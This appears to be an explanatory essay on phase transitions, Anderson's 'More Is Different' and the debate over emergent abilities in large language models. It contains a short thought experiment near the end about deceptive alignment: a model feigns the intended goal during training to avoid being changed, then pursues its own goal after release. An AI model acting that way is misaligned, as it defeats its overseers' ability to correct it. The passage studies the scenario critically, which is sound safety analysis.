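# Phase transitions and "more is different": physics analogies in machine learning

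## What physicists mean by emergence and phase transitions

A phase transition is an abrupt change in the large-scale state of a system at a critical value of some quantity, as when water freezes at 0 °C. Physicists have been developing a theory of such changes since the 1880s. Drawing on that theory, Philip Anderson's *More Is Different* (1972) argued more generally that a large collection of simple parts can behave in ways nobody would guess from the parts. Since the 1980s, and far more often since 2022, machine learning researchers have borrowed both the theory and Anderson's title for neural networks. Some take the title as a reason to expect surprises from larger AI models. Others have calculated that simplified networks undergo transitions that meet the physicists' definition. Critics answer that the physics terms do not fit language models, or that the reported jumps come from the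 way researchers measure performance.

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units, each of which adds up its inputs using adjustable weights and passes on a result. Training gradually changes those weights until the network's outputs on a large set of examples are close to the desired ones. Scale means the size of a network and its training, which researchers measure by the number of parameters (adjustable weights), the amount of data or the amount of computation.

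### Anderson's essay

Anderson, who worked on solids, was writing against a ranking of the sciences. The physicist Victor Weisskopf had divided research into "intensive" work, which looks for fundamental laws, and "extensive" work, which explains phenomena using known laws, and had classed solid-state physics as extensive. Anderson had recently heard a leader in materials science repeat this division at a meeting as a reason to accept that the field had few or no fundamental problems.

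Anderson fully accepts what he calls the reductionist hypothesis, that all matter of which we have detailed knowledge, including living bodies and minds, obeys one set of basic laws. He rejects the constructionist hypothesis, which people tend to assume along with it, that we have "the ability to start from those laws and reconstruct the universe". He argues that this hypothesis fails because of scale and complexity. The sciences can be ordered so that the objects of each obey the laws of the one below (chemistry rests on the physics of many particles, molecular biology on chemistry, and so on up to the social sciences), but each step has required new concepts and generalisations, and finding them took as much invention as the step before. He does not mean that different basic laws take over at large scales, as general relativity does for the cosmos. Ordinary matter obeys electrodynamics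 and quantum theory at every size he discusses.

Anderson offers as evidence broken symmetry, in which the state of a system lacks a symmetry that its underlying laws have. He describes a symmetry as a change of viewpoint that leaves the system looking the same, such as a swap of left and right.

Anderson starts with ammonia, a molecule of one nitrogen and three hydrogen atoms that chemists draw as a pyramid with the nitrogen at the tip. The nitrogen is negatively charged and the hydrogens are positively charged, so the pyramid should have an electric dipole moment, a lasting separation of charge along one direction. But in quantum theory, a state that does not change with time cannot have a dipole moment, because the laws are the same for the pyramid and its mirror image, and an unchanging state must share that symmetry. The pyramid does change, because the nitrogen tunnels through the triangle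 of hydrogens (a quantum particle can cross a barrier that it lacks the energy to climb) and turns the pyramid inside out about 30 billion times a second. Only an equal mixture of the pyramid and its inverse stays the same over time, and that mixture has no dipole moment.

Then he makes the molecule heavier. Hydrogen phosphide, twice the weight of ammonia, inverts at a tenth of the rate. Nobody has observed phosphorus trifluoride inverting at a measurable rate, although theory says that it would do so in a reasonable time. A sugar molecule has about 40 atoms, and those that living things make all spiral the same way and never invert, by tunnelling or by heat. By this point the chemist may as well forget the mirror symmetry. In Anderson's phrase the symmetry laws have been "not repealed, but broken". (A chemist who synthesises sugar near thermal equilibrium still gets equal numbers of left-handed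 and right-handed molecules, so in the population as a whole the symmetry survives. It took life to produce the imbalance.)

Some crystals carry a dipole moment in every repeating cell. The state with all the moments reversed has exactly the same energy, but the crystal is too large for heat or tunnelling to convert one state into the other within the age of the universe. An ordinary crystal breaks a more basic symmetry, since the laws treat every point of space alike but the crystal has atoms at some points and none at others. The hardest case in "More Is Different" is the superconductor, a metal that carries current without resistance. The symmetry it breaks is hard even to picture, and physicists had every law they needed to explain superconductivity thirty years before they did so.

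In Anderson's series of molecules from ammonia to sugar, inversion gradually slows with size until, for practical purposes, it stops, with no particular size marking the change. His essay describes sharp changes only in the N → ∞ limit, an idealisation in which the number of parts N goes to infinity. There, he writes, matter undergoes "mathematically sharp, singular" transitions into states of lower symmetry.

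The usual word for this is now emergence, meaning a qualitative change in a whole system that comes from a quantitative change in its parts. *On emergence from the perspective of physical science* (2017) traces the word to John Stuart Mill in 1843 and George Henry Lewes in 1875. Anderson avoided it in his 1972 essay, as *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Quantum Systems* (2013) points out.

Philosophers disagree about whether Anderson's emergence is weak or strong. Emergence is weak when the behaviour of the whole follows in principle from the laws of the parts, however hard the derivation, and strong when it does not follow even in principle. *On the Topic of Emergence from an Effective Field Theory Perspective* (2019) classes Anderson's view as weak, because he holds that basic laws do explain the new concepts of physics, even if the explanation takes thirty years. *Strong emergence in condensed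 matter physics* (2019) argues that he affirms reductionism more than once but then gives excellent arguments against it. The weak reading fits his words better. He calls building up from the parts "all but impossible", which describes what people can manage, and he never suggests that a complete calculation would fail to predict superconductivity.

Anderson was cautious about extending the idea beyond physics. In the 1972 essay he speculated about DNA and about regular pulses in living things, but conceded that there may be "no useful parallel" between the way complexity arises in simple physical systems and the way it arises in cultures and organisms. In *Is Complexity Physics?*, Anderson (1991) recalled the essay as an early manifesto and explained "emergent" as a philosophers' term for properties that do not already exist in the underlying material. The column opens with university departments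 that have to judge work in "strange fields", including neural networks and learning systems. He welcomed exchange between subjects but feared that a general science of complexity might go the way of General Systems Theory, which he thought well-meant and premature, and he asked for specific mechanisms that people could test. In an interview with Matthews (2012), *Questions and answers with Philip W. Anderson*, he said that "more" in his title meant a change of scale and "different" meant a conceptually new set of phenomena, and that he had thought of the essay as "a purely personal letting off of steam".

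Anderson's argument can support a claim about AI models only by showing that emergence is possible in general. The mechanism has to come from another source. Physicists have a mechanism for magnets and fluids, and a precise vocabulary for describing it.

### Phases, order parameters and the infinite system

A phase is a qualitatively distinct state of matter, such as ice, liquid water or steam. Physicists describe a transition between phases with two quantities. The control parameter is what the experimenter varies to drive the system from one phase to another, such as temperature, pressure or an applied magnetic field. The order parameter is a measurable large-scale quantity that tells the phases apart. Kadanoff (2009), in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*, gives as examples the density of a fluid that turns to gas, the magnetisation of a magnet, and the size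 of the connected cluster in percolation (where randomly placed links join into one network).

The standard toy system is the Ising model, a simplified model of a magnet. Each site of a regular grid has a spin, a tiny magnet that can point only up or down, and two neighbouring spins have less energy when they point the same way. At temperature T, an arrangement of spins with energy E occurs with a probability proportional to e^(−E/T). When T is high, all arrangements are about equally likely and the spins point at random. When T is low, most of the probability is on the arrangements with the least energy, in which the spins point the same way. The magnetisation m is the average over all the spins, counting up as +1 and down as −1, so it is 0 for an even split and 1 when every spin points up.

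On a large enough grid, this system has both main kinds of transition. If the system is cold and an outside magnetic field changes slowly from "up" to "down", the magnetisation jumps from a positive value to the opposite negative one as the field passes through zero. A transition at which the order parameter jumps is first-order, and the freezing of water is a familiar example. If the field is off and the magnet cools from a high temperature, the magnetisation stays at zero down to a critical temperature, then grows continuously, with a kink at the critical point. This is a second-order transition, which Kadanoff calls continuous.

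*Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (Hohm, 2026) draws the same distinction more formally, using the free energy. This is −T times the logarithm of the sum of e^(−E/T) over all possible arrangements, and differentiating it gives the system's large-scale properties in equilibrium. At a first-order transition, the free energy per spin is continuous but its first derivative does not exist. At a second-order transition, the first derivative exists but the second does not.

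By this definition, a finite system cannot have a phase transition. For a finite number of spins, the sum has a finite number of terms, each a smooth, positive function of temperature and field. The sum is therefore smooth and positive too, and its logarithm is smooth, so the free energy has no kinks or jumps. A true singularity requires an infinite sum, and so the thermodynamic limit, an idealisation in which the number of parts goes to infinity. Physicists did not find this obvious. Kadanoff reports that the audience at a 1937 meeting could not agree whether the sum could account for a sharp transition at all, and the chair, Hendrik Kramers, put the question to a vote.

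A simple model of a magnet shows how a jump forms as a system grows. Suppose N spins are locked together so tightly that they can only flip as one block. In a field h, measured in units of temperature, their average magnetisation is tanh(Nh), where tanh is a smooth S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. At h = 0.01, the average magnetisation is 0.01 for a single spin, 0.76 for a block of a hundred, and almost exactly 1 for a block of ten thousand. The curve is smooth for every finite N, but it gets steeper around h = 0 as N grows and becomes a step only at infinite N.

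Hohm's everyday example is a bucket of water left outside on a winter day. It holds about 10^25 molecules, a finite number, so strictly speaking its free energy is smooth. But close to 0 °C the water's properties change so steeply that no instrument could distinguish the change from a discontinuity. Physicists take the infinite limit to find the temperatures at which large finite systems change this steeply.

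Kadanoff argues that phase transitions are partly a product of the human imagination, since they come from extrapolating the behaviour of large bodies to infinity. Anderson had been troubled by the same step. He argued that nobody could derive the shape of an atomic nucleus from first principles, because that would require treating an infinite collection of particles exactly and then applying the result to a nucleus with a limited number of them, and both steps are impossible. In *Less is Different* (2011), the philosopher Jeremy Butterfield argues that emergence and reduction are compatible. He takes emergence to mean new and robust behaviour and reduction to mean deduction, and works through four examples, including phase transitions, in which one can deduce the new behaviour by letting N go to infinity. He adds that a weaker form of the behaviour, a steep but smooth change, already appears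 at finite N and is the physically real one. That seems right, and it matters for neural networks, which are all finite. A finite network cannot have a transition in the strict sense, but neither can a bucket of water, so finiteness alone is not an argument against the analogy.

A rapid change that would stay smooth even in an infinite system is a crossover, not a phase transition. The Ising model on a line, where each spin is coupled only to its two neighbours, is a simple example. A break between a stretch of up spins and a stretch of down spins takes the same energy wherever it falls, and a long line has many places for one. At any temperature above zero, some breaks therefore occur and the line as a whole has no magnetisation. Ising solved this model exactly and found no transition. Hohm's version of the solution gives the free energy per spin as −T ln(2 cosh(J/T)), where J is the strength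 of the coupling, and this function is smooth at every temperature above zero. Rudolf Peierls and Robert Griffiths proved that the model does have a transition on a two-dimensional grid, so whether an infinite system has a transition depends on how its parts connect.

At a single system size, a crossover and a rounded-off transition can look identical. Physicists tell them apart by comparing systems of several sizes, a method called finite-size scaling.

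### A magnet one can solve on paper

The simplest model with a transition connects every spin to every other with equal strength. Physicists call it the mean-field magnet, or the Curie–Weiss model after Pierre Curie and Pierre Weiss. With no outside field, each spin feels only the average of all the rest, which is m itself. A spin that can point two ways in a field of strength h at temperature T has an average value of tanh(h/T). Put the average m in the place of the field, and the magnetisation has to satisfy an equation in which it appears on both sides:

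m = tanh(m/t)

Here t is the temperature divided by its critical value. (Hohm writes the same equation in terms of β = 1/t.)

The equation m = tanh(m/t) always has the solution m = 0. If t is 1 or more, it has no positive solution, because tanh(x) is less than x for every positive x, so tanh(m/t) is less than m/t, which is at most m. The magnet therefore has no magnetisation above the critical temperature.

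When t is below 1, the right-hand side is close to m/t for small m, which is now larger than m. The right-hand side never exceeds 1, so it is smaller than m when m is large, and the two sides must be equal somewhere in between. This happens at m ≈ 0.17 for t = 0.99, m ≈ 0.53 for t = 0.9, and m ≈ 0.96 for t = 0.5. The same values with a minus sign are also solutions. The solution m = 0 still exists but is no longer the most probable state.

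A continuous transition can begin so abruptly that an experimenter with a coarse thermometer could mistake it for a jump. Cooling by one per cent below the critical point produces 17 per cent of full magnetisation. Close to t = 1 the solution is approximately t√(3(1 − t)), so the magnetisation grows as the square root of the distance from the critical point. Cooling by only a hundredth of one per cent therefore still gives m ≈ 0.017, about a tenth of the magnetisation for a hundredth of the cooling.

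The same model shows how size breaks the symmetry. Flipping every spin leaves the energy unchanged, so for any finite number of spins the two magnetised states are equally probable, and the magnetisation averages to zero over a long enough time. A magnet that flips one spin at a time has to pass through an even split to get from one state to the other. The probability of that split can be calculated by counting the arrangements and weighting them by their energy. At t = 0.5 with ten spins, the fully up state is about 87 times as probable as an even split, so the magnet reverses fairly often. With a hundred spins, the most probable magnetisation has around 5 × 10^14 times the weight of the even split, so a reversal can take a very long time, as inversion does for the larger molecules in the ammonia series.

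Anderson came to object to using magnets to illustrate broken symmetry. *Bogoliubov's Vision* (2011) quotes him as saying that the analogy is false for an ordinary ferromagnet whose atoms can point in any direction, because its fully aligned state is already an exact stationary state under the physical laws. The proper examples are superconductors and antiferromagnets, in which neighbouring atoms point opposite ways. His objection concerns quantum magnets with a continuous choice of directions, so it doesn't apply to the mean-field model, whose spins can point only two ways.

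The magnet is also a simple example of universality, the fact that systems with different details behave identically near a critical point. A stronger coupling between the spins only raises the critical temperature, so every mean-field magnet follows the same curve when temperature is measured in t. Universality holds even between chemically unrelated materials. *What is emergence, after all?* (2025) connects it with the critical point, where both the distance over which parts of the system stay correlated and the time the system needs to settle grow without limit. Systems then fall into classes, each with one large-scale theory, and an observer cannot tell from the large-scale behaviour alone which microscopic system produced it.

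### Four claims under one title

"More is different" can stand for at least four claims, about novelty, discontinuity, irreducibility and unpredictability, and an argument that establishes one may not establish the others. *Emergence* (McKenzie, 2025), a long review of the idea across the sciences, uses only novelty in its definition, so an emergent property is one that the individual parts do not have. Many writers add one or more of the other three, but McKenzie says nobody has established whether these are necessary or sufficient for novelty.

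| Claim | What it asserts | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | The whole has a kind of behaviour that its parts lack | The parts already have it to a lesser degree |
| Sharpness | The behaviour sets in abruptly | The change stays gradual however large the system |
| Autonomy | The behaviour obeys laws of its own, stated in large-scale quantities | Predicting it takes the details of the parts |
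| Unpredictability | Small systems do not reveal the behaviour | A trend measured on small systems continues into large ones |

Each of these four properties can hold without the other three, as ordinary objects show. A bicycle chain bends although none of its links does. This behavior is novel, but three links are enough to show it, each further link adds a little more, and the geometry of the joints fully explains it. A pan balance with a one-kilogram weight on one side tips abruptly when someone adds the last one-gram bead to the other, but anyone who has weighed one bead can predict when. A jar of thin gas obeys an equation relating pressure, volume and temperature that is the same whether one treats the atoms with classical or quantum mechanics, so it has the autonomy that Anderson claimed for the higher sciences. But nothing changes abruptly, half a jar obeys the same equation, and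 McKenzie counts gases among the states without novelty. If a factory spoils one bolt in a million, a crate of a hundred will almost certainly contain no bad bolts, while a shipment of ten million will contain about ten. A small sample will probably miss the defect that appears in the large one, although each bad bolt is bad by itself.

Claims of emergence in physics usually combine several features, such as an abrupt change and a new property, but these do not always occur together. Boiling is abrupt, and the density can drop by a factor of a thousand. But McKenzie argues that a liquid and a gas do not differ in kind, because raising the temperature and pressure enough to go around the critical point can turn one into the other without a jump. He also lists several materials that acquire new properties through a smooth crossover as they cool, including glasses and Kondo systems, which are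 metals containing magnetic impurities. Using a jump as the test for a new property would therefore miss these materials and wrongly include boiling.

Physicists obtain autonomous large-scale laws by coarse-graining, which means replacing many microscopic variables with a few large-scale ones that still predict the system's behaviour. The mean-field equation is such a law, since it contains m and t but no individual spins. Superconductors with very different crystal structures and chemical compositions all obey the same set of equations. Because so many details drop out, a theory can match an experiment while describing the parts incorrectly, which McKenzie sees as a drawback.

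Anderson is cited most freely for the claim that emergent behaviour is unpredictable, but the record in physics is mixed. Theorists who knew the microscopic laws failed to foresee superconductivity, superfluid helium and quasicrystals. However, McKenzie names new states of matter that theorists did predict, such as Bose–Einstein condensation in thin gases (a large share of the atoms drop into one quantum state) and topological insulators, which conduct only at their surfaces. In each case they worked from a simplified model rather than the full equations for a particular material. McKenzie also separates the question of whether one can calculate the behaviour from the parts and the question of whether anybody did so before an experiment found it. Theorists did calculate superconductivity from the parts, but only after experiments had found it.

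The mean-field magnet has novelty, autonomy and, in the limit of infinitely many spins, sharpness. It lacks unpredictability because its equation can be solved for any number of spins, and even ten spins at t = 0.5 show the trend.

In the magnet, size and the control parameter, temperature, are also separate quantities. Adding spins at a fixed temperature never moves the system across its critical point, but it makes the change with temperature steeper and the magnetised states last longer. Someone who says that a neural network became different because it became larger is treating size as the control parameter. That may be legitimate, since in some models the critical value of one quantity depends on another, but it needs an argument. It also requires deciding how to measure size. For a large language model, a neural network trained to predict text, McKenzie suggests the number of parameters,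 the amount of training data or the run time.

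## The case that larger models will behave in new ways

Some machine learning researchers treat size as the control parameter, and Jacob Steinhardt has argued for this at the greatest length. In January 2022 he began a series of blog posts, *More Is Different for AI*, named after Anderson's essay. He argues that machine learning systems have already changed qualitatively as they grew, that such changes occur throughout the sciences, and that researchers should therefore expect more of them in machine learning.

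The main post, *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different* (2022), uses "emergence" for any qualitative change that comes from a quantitative increase in scale, and reserves "phase transition" for sharp changes. Uranium packed densely enough starts a nuclear reaction, which is a sharp change. The division of labour developed gradually. In small populations nearly everyone had to farm or hunt, and as populations grew, more people could do other work.

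Steinhardt is arguing with his fellow machine learning researchers, most of whom, he says, predict the future by extending measured trends. He calls this approach the Engineering worldview. The Philosophy worldview relies more on thought experiments about systems far more capable than any that exist. Steinhardt mostly held the Engineering worldview when he entered the field in 2011, and emergence troubles him because it is a reason to think the trends will break.

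### Four shifts in machine learning

Steinhardt's oldest example is the arrival of machine learning itself, which he dates to around 1995. Researchers had discussed learning from data since the 1950s, and Warren Weaver proposed statistical translation between languages in 1949, but IBM published its first statistical translation model only in 1988. That model learned from 2.87 million sentences, which would have been difficult to use before the 1980s. In 2021 dollars, a gigabyte of storage cost over $100,000 in 1981 and around $9,000 in 1990. Storing even MNIST, a small collection of handwritten digits, would have taken about $4,000 of hardware in 1981, compared with a few dollars when it came out in 1998.

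Cheaper computation and larger datasets did the same for deep neural networks around 2015, by his estimate. Simpler algorithms tend to beat these networks when data and computation are scarce, but the networks do far better when there is enough of both. Translation moved from systems full of hand-written rules and features to networks that learned their own, and then to general language models that engineers adapted with a little extra training.

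The example from 2020 is few-shot learning, in which a user puts a few worked examples of a task into the prompt and the model follows their pattern, with no change to its weights. OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 could do this although nobody had trained them for it. Steinhardt points to GPT-3's translation scores, which rise from about 5 to about 25 between 100 million and 400 million parameters on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with human translations. The last of the four, from 2021, is "grokking", in which a small network suddenly starts to get new examples right long after it has fitted its training examples.

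Steinhardt calls all four shifts "phase transitions" when he dates them, which does not match his own definition. As storage became cheaper over decades, the methods that researchers found worth using changed, but no existing system acquired a new behaviour. In grokking, the network stays the same size while training gets longer. Only few-shot learning is a case of a larger network doing something new. The other cases still matter for forecasting. Someone who compared algorithms on the small datasets of 2005 would have concluded that neural networks were unpromising, and would have been wrong about 2015 for exactly the reason Steinhardt gives.

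The case therefore rests mostly on few-shot learning, for which the evidence is mixed. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, describes the same translation results as "a smooth trend of improvement with model capacity". Both descriptions are defensible, because scores rise steeply over the fourfold increase in size that Steinhardt picked out and keep rising after it. At 175 billion parameters, the top of the range, scores lie between 21 and 41 depending on the language pair, so a model already at 25 had at most about 16 points left to gain from a further four-hundredfold increase in size.

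Other tasks in the GPT-3 paper behaved quite differently from one another:

- **Arithmetic:** There is a large jump between the models with 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. The larger one is reliable at adding and subtracting two-digit numbers and usually right with three digits. OpenAI had no model of intermediate size in the comparison, so the rise could be abrupt or spread over the whole thirteenfold gap.
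- **Adversarial inference:** The task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or neither. Every smaller model scored about 33 per cent, which is what guessing gives, and the largest began to do better in the third and last round of questions.
- **Ambiguous pronouns:** Scores on a hard test of what a pronoun refers to rose fairly smoothly with size.
- **Everyday physics:** Scores rose only slightly with size.
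- **Word meanings:** Asked whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, even the largest model scored 49.4 per cent, no better than a coin.

This one paper therefore contains enough examples to fill a list of sudden changes, of gradual ones, or of no change at all. Steinhardt cites the arithmetic result among several examples he considers less clear-cut than his main four. Wei and colleagues later collected many more curves like the arithmetic one.

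Steinhardt also concludes from the dates 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021 that emergent shifts are becoming more frequent. An Engineer who extends trends must therefore also expect trends to break more often, and in that sense, he says, pure extrapolation defeats itself. But the gaps of twenty years, five years and one year may come from how closely he looked at each period. The two early entries each sum up a decade or more of work across a whole field, while the later ones are single findings from the two years before he wrote. A historian writing in 2040 might merge the last two or leave out grokking. Steinhardt concedes in a footnote that selection bias and recency probably affect the list, but he predicts that a carefully curated list would show the same pattern and offers to bet on it.

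### A prior from the other sciences

In an appendix to the series, Steinhardt admits that extrapolating from four cases is "pretty sketchy", since they could be the start of a trend or "cherry-picked to tell a story". When data are scarce, a prior helps, which is an estimate of how likely something is before looking at the case at hand. Steinhardt bases his on how common emergence is in other fields.

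Steinhardt's examples come from biology, chemistry and engineering. Geckos can climb walls because their feet carry tiny structures made of many keratin molecules, and a structure with too little keratin would not stick. Siloles, a class of molecule, glow only when packed together, because packing makes them rigid. DNA has enough possible states to store a genome, unlike a small molecule. Fruit flies, whose eyesight is close to the minimum for detecting objects, have eyes of 16,000 cells. A few ants wander about and starve, but a large number form a colony that sustains itself. A radio needs only a few transistors, an arithmetic unit about 170, and a microprocessor thousands. Steinhardt concludes that emergence is very common in the sciences, most of all in biology, and should be the default expectation for machine learning. He reports that forming this prior changed his views about as much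 as the four historical cases together.

An example with invented numbers shows how much such a prior can affect a forecast. A researcher initially thinks there is a 25 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 3, that the next thousandfold increase in scale will bring a new kind of behaviour. Under Bayes' rule, the researcher multiplies these odds by a factor for each independent piece of evidence. The factor is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. If the four shifts deserve a factor of 3, the odds become 3 to 3, or 50 per cent. If the comparison with other sciences deserves the same factor, the odds become 9 to 3, or 75 per cent. A researcher who accepts the four shifts but rejects the comparison stays at 50 per cent. One who also suspects that Steinhardt chose the four shifts because they fitted his argument might cut their factor to 1.5,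 giving odds of 1.5 to 3, or 33 per cent.

A list of examples cannot settle whether the comparison deserves a factor of 3. There are so many growing systems that one could fill several pages with emergent ones whether nine-tenths of growing systems changed in kind or only a twentieth. Evidence that would be just as likely if the claim were false has a factor of 1 and should not change anyone's odds. The odds should depend on how often growing systems change in kind. If someone picked forty growing systems at random and found that thirty had changed in kind, odds of 3 to 1 for the next one would be reasonable. If the thirty came from a search for systems that change, the number that didn't change might be ten or three hundred, and the odds might be 3 to 1 or 1 to 10.

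### Which systems belong in the comparison

Steinhardt's lists include only systems that changed as they grew, but systems that grow without changing are easy to find, even ones closely related to his own examples. A lump of natural uranium metal never sustains a chain reaction, whatever its size. Fermi's 1942 reactor worked because he set the uranium in graphite, which slows the neutrons, so arrangement mattered as much as amount. The jar of thin gas is another example, as is the liver, which does much the same job in an elephant as in a mouse.

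People were having a related argument about the word "emergence" before Steinhardt's series. *Is Emergence Magic?* quotes an exchange in which a commenter called superconductivity and ferromagnetism perfect examples of emergence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, replied that non-superconductivity and non-ferromagnetism were emergent too, and that this was the problem. Another commenter objected that a metal that does not superconduct is made of smaller pieces that do not superconduct either, so nothing new appears. The objection is right on the definition used here. A fair count would also have to include materials like this metal, because most materials people meet are of this ordinary kind.

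McKenzie, whose review covers far more fields than Steinhardt's appendix, also finds emergent phenomena everywhere. But his definition requires only that a property be new, so his survey doesn't show how often a further increase in size brings another new property, or how often it does so abruptly. Steinhardt's examples have the same limit. Haemoglobin carries oxygen in a way that no small molecule could, but it doesn't follow that a haemoglobin molecule ten times larger would do something new again.

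Steinhardt takes his title from a physicist, but he considers biology the closest match for machine learning. Both fields study objects shaped by an optimisation process, which is evolution in biology and gradient descent in machine learning (the standard training method, which repeatedly nudges the weights in whatever direction reduces the error). These objects consist of simple, well-understood parts, but they are hard to understand as wholes because the optimiser has combined the parts in complicated ways. Steinhardt doesn't rely on the comparison between artificial and biological neurons, which he thinks people overdo. Physics fits less well because its laws have symmetries that nobody should expect in a neural network. Economics also studies complex systems, but economists can seldom run controlled experiments, whereas machine learning researchers run them more easily than biologists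 do.

The similarity with biology suggests a better argument than the list does, although Steinhardt does not spell it out. Larger systems can hold some structures that small ones cannot, such as a molecule with enough states to store a genome. An optimiser searches for whatever helps, so it may find a useful structure once one becomes possible. No such search happens in a gas, which may be why a gas can grow indefinitely without doing anything new. This argument supplies a mechanism for AI, which Anderson's could not. It does not involve broken symmetry, and it gives no reason to expect a sharp change. The relevant comparison is also much narrower, covering only systems that an optimiser has shaped for some purpose and then made larger. Evolution provides cases on both sides. Steinhardt thinks it plausible that humans differ from other primates mainly in having more neurons, which would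 be the closest parallel to a larger network. The elephant's liver is also an optimised organ, but it grew larger without becoming a different kind of organ.

Steinhardt's prior depends largely on the choice of comparison class. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* makes the same criticism of a related argument, which infers how fast AI could transform the physical world from how fast fruit fly populations double. It says such analogies can show that something is possible, but are otherwise weak evidence and "prone to reference class tennis", in which each side picks the comparison that suits it.

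Yudkowsky objects that the word "emergence" predicts nothing. *Reply to The Futility of Emergence* quotes him as saying that a person who learns that a mind is an emergent phenomenon can make no new predictions about it, and that the hypothesis "has no moving parts". The reply argues that calling a property emergent means claiming that the whole is more than the sum of its parts, which isn't true of everything. Elementary particles already have size and mass, for instance. This gives the word a meaning, but it doesn't help anyone predict which property will appear in a larger system, or when. A reader of Steinhardt's post commented that Hegel had already noticed the passage from quantity into quality, and that Marx and Engels had made it a law, but a principle that general rules out very little.

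Another reader objected that all of Steinhardt's evidence for sudden shifts came from Engineering, and that it showed at most that such shifts are hard to predict, not that Philosophy predicts them any better. Steinhardt replied that he had not claimed either approach was superior. He said that machine learning is usually about 95 per cent empirical work and 5 per cent philosophy, and that he would like something nearer to half and half, though his own taste is 70 to 30. The objection still holds, because if emergence makes trends unreliable, that only lowers confidence in one method, and another method would need its own record of success before anyone relied on it more.

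### Other uses of the word around 2021

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) made a similar argument a few months before Steinhardt. This long Stanford report is about models that developers train broadly and then adapt to many tasks, and it sums up the subject in two words, one of which is emergence. It defines emergence differently from Steinhardt, as behaviour that is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed". Scale is not essential to this definition. When a simple program learns from examples how to sort email, its sorting method is emergent whether the program has ten parameters or ten billion. The report adds that larger scale has also led to surprising emergence, and its example is again GPT-3. With 175 billion parameters against GPT-2's 1.5 billion, GPT-3 can learn a task from its prompt, an ability "neither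 specifically trained for nor anticipated to arise".

The comparison between GPT-2 and GPT-3 does not isolate the effect of parameter count, because the GPT-3 models were also trained on more data. Steinhardt notes that the size at which an ability appears varies with the training data. According to his figures, a GPT-3 model with about 400 million parameters, roughly a quarter of the size of GPT-2, already reached 25 BLEU in few-shot translation.

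Bommasani and colleagues' practical worry is the combination of emergence and homogenisation. Nearly all the best language systems of the time derived from a handful of base models, so a flaw in one base model would pass to everything built on it. When a model's behaviour emerges without anyone designing it, nobody has a list of its flaws. This argument is stronger than Steinhardt's because it doesn't depend on abrupt changes or an analogy with physics.

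In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), Hendrycks and colleagues use the language of complex systems and attribute to machine learning systems "properties of self-organizing systems such as spontaneously emergent capabilities". They cite two papers for this, including the GPT-3 paper, but neither had described its own results in those terms. Steinhardt is one of the four authors, so this paper and his own work on the subject should not count as independent sources. GPT-3 is the main example in nearly all of this literature.

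Ganguli and colleagues argue in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that large models combine a predictable loss with unpredictable specific capabilities. Training reduces the loss, which is a penalty for giving low probability to the word that actually comes next, averaged over a large body of text. The loss falls along a regular curve as scale increases, and researchers call the formulas for such curves scaling laws.

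A model's average loss can fall predictably while its particular abilities change unpredictably, as another invented example shows. Suppose that one word in a million in the training text is the answer to a sum, that the average penalty is 2 per word, and that a model which learns to add cuts its penalty on those answers from 5 to 0. The average loss falls by only 0.000005, too little to notice, although the model has gone from no arithmetic to perfect arithmetic. The average can therefore follow a law to many decimal places without revealing a change in any particular ability. This differs from Anderson's examples, in which physicists know the parts but are surprised by the whole. It is more like a gas, whose pressure obeys a simple law although nobody can say where a given molecule will be. Ganguli and colleagues argue that this combination matters for policy, because predictable loss makes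 companies fairly confident of a return and so encourages them to build larger models quickly, while the unpredictable abilities make it hard to foresee what will happen when they release one.

### From new abilities to new failures

In *ML Systems Will Have Weird Failure Modes*, a post of 26 January 2022, Steinhardt applies emergence to safety through a thought experiment called deceptive alignment. It concerns a model that perfectly optimises a goal of its own, different from the reward its designers use in training, and that values the future nearly as much as the present. At each training step the designers score the model's action and adjust its weights towards actions that score higher. If the model simply pursued its own goal, these adjustments would make later versions pursue that goal less. Its best plan is to do what the designers reward until training ends, so that the adjustments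 leave it roughly unchanged, and to switch to its own goal after release. During training it would behave exactly like a model with the intended goal.

Steinhardt's first reaction was that this was "pretty crazy and implausible". He realized he thought so because machine learning systems at the time were poor at long-term planning and at understanding their own situation. Both abilities could emerge later without anyone designing them, so he came to discount that reaction.

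This use of emergence is modest and sound. It removes a reason for dismissing the scenario but gives no reason to expect it. Steinhardt warns in a footnote that emergence does not justify predicting whatever one likes. One needs a reason to expect the particular ability, and his is that planning and awareness of one's surroundings help with a wide range of tasks, so training on varied data is likely to produce them.

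He has other doubts that emergence does not resolve. It is unclear why a model would maximise a reward function. A deceptive model reaches the lowest possible training error, but so does an honest one, and which of them training produces depends on biases in the training process that nobody understands well. Reward functions are simpler than strategies and models usually learn them faster, so by the time a model can make long-term plans it should already have a good picture of what its designers want. Most agents, including people, do not maximise any reward function except in a trivial sense. Complicated stories about the future are also almost always wrong. He expects something like the story to happen, but with many details different. He wants more research on supervising how a model reaches its outputs, on whether networks develop "drives" comparable to hunger or curiosity, and on whether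 larger models fail more badly in unfamiliar situations. The evidence he knew of on the last question suggested that they fail less badly.

One commenter found even this too generous. He wrote that the argument relies on the unjustified assumption that self-awareness or deception is likely to arise in training, and that it is never tied to the details of real systems. Steinhardt partly answers this in a footnote, which gives a reason to expect planning and awareness but gives none to expect deception in particular.

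Steinhardt's preferred example of an emergent danger is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi built in an abandoned football stadium in Chicago. It held 12,400 pounds of uranium metal in a pile 57 layers high. Left alone, the pile would have consumed itself within two hours and killed everyone nearby. Size is the control parameter here. Each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split others. A larger pile loses a smaller share of them through its surface, and at the critical size the reaction sustains itself. A pile just short of critical multiplies stray neutrons more and more strongly as it grows, and an experimenter can measure that, so Steinhardt's description of a 56-layer pile as doing nothing is not quite right. Fermi knew from theory and careful monitoring that the threshold lay between layers 56 and 57. He also had cadmium rods that absorbed neutrons, and he ran the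 reaction at half a watt for several minutes before shutting it down. Steinhardt writes that with AI we have no equivalent of the cadmium rods and no measure of how close the system is to critical.

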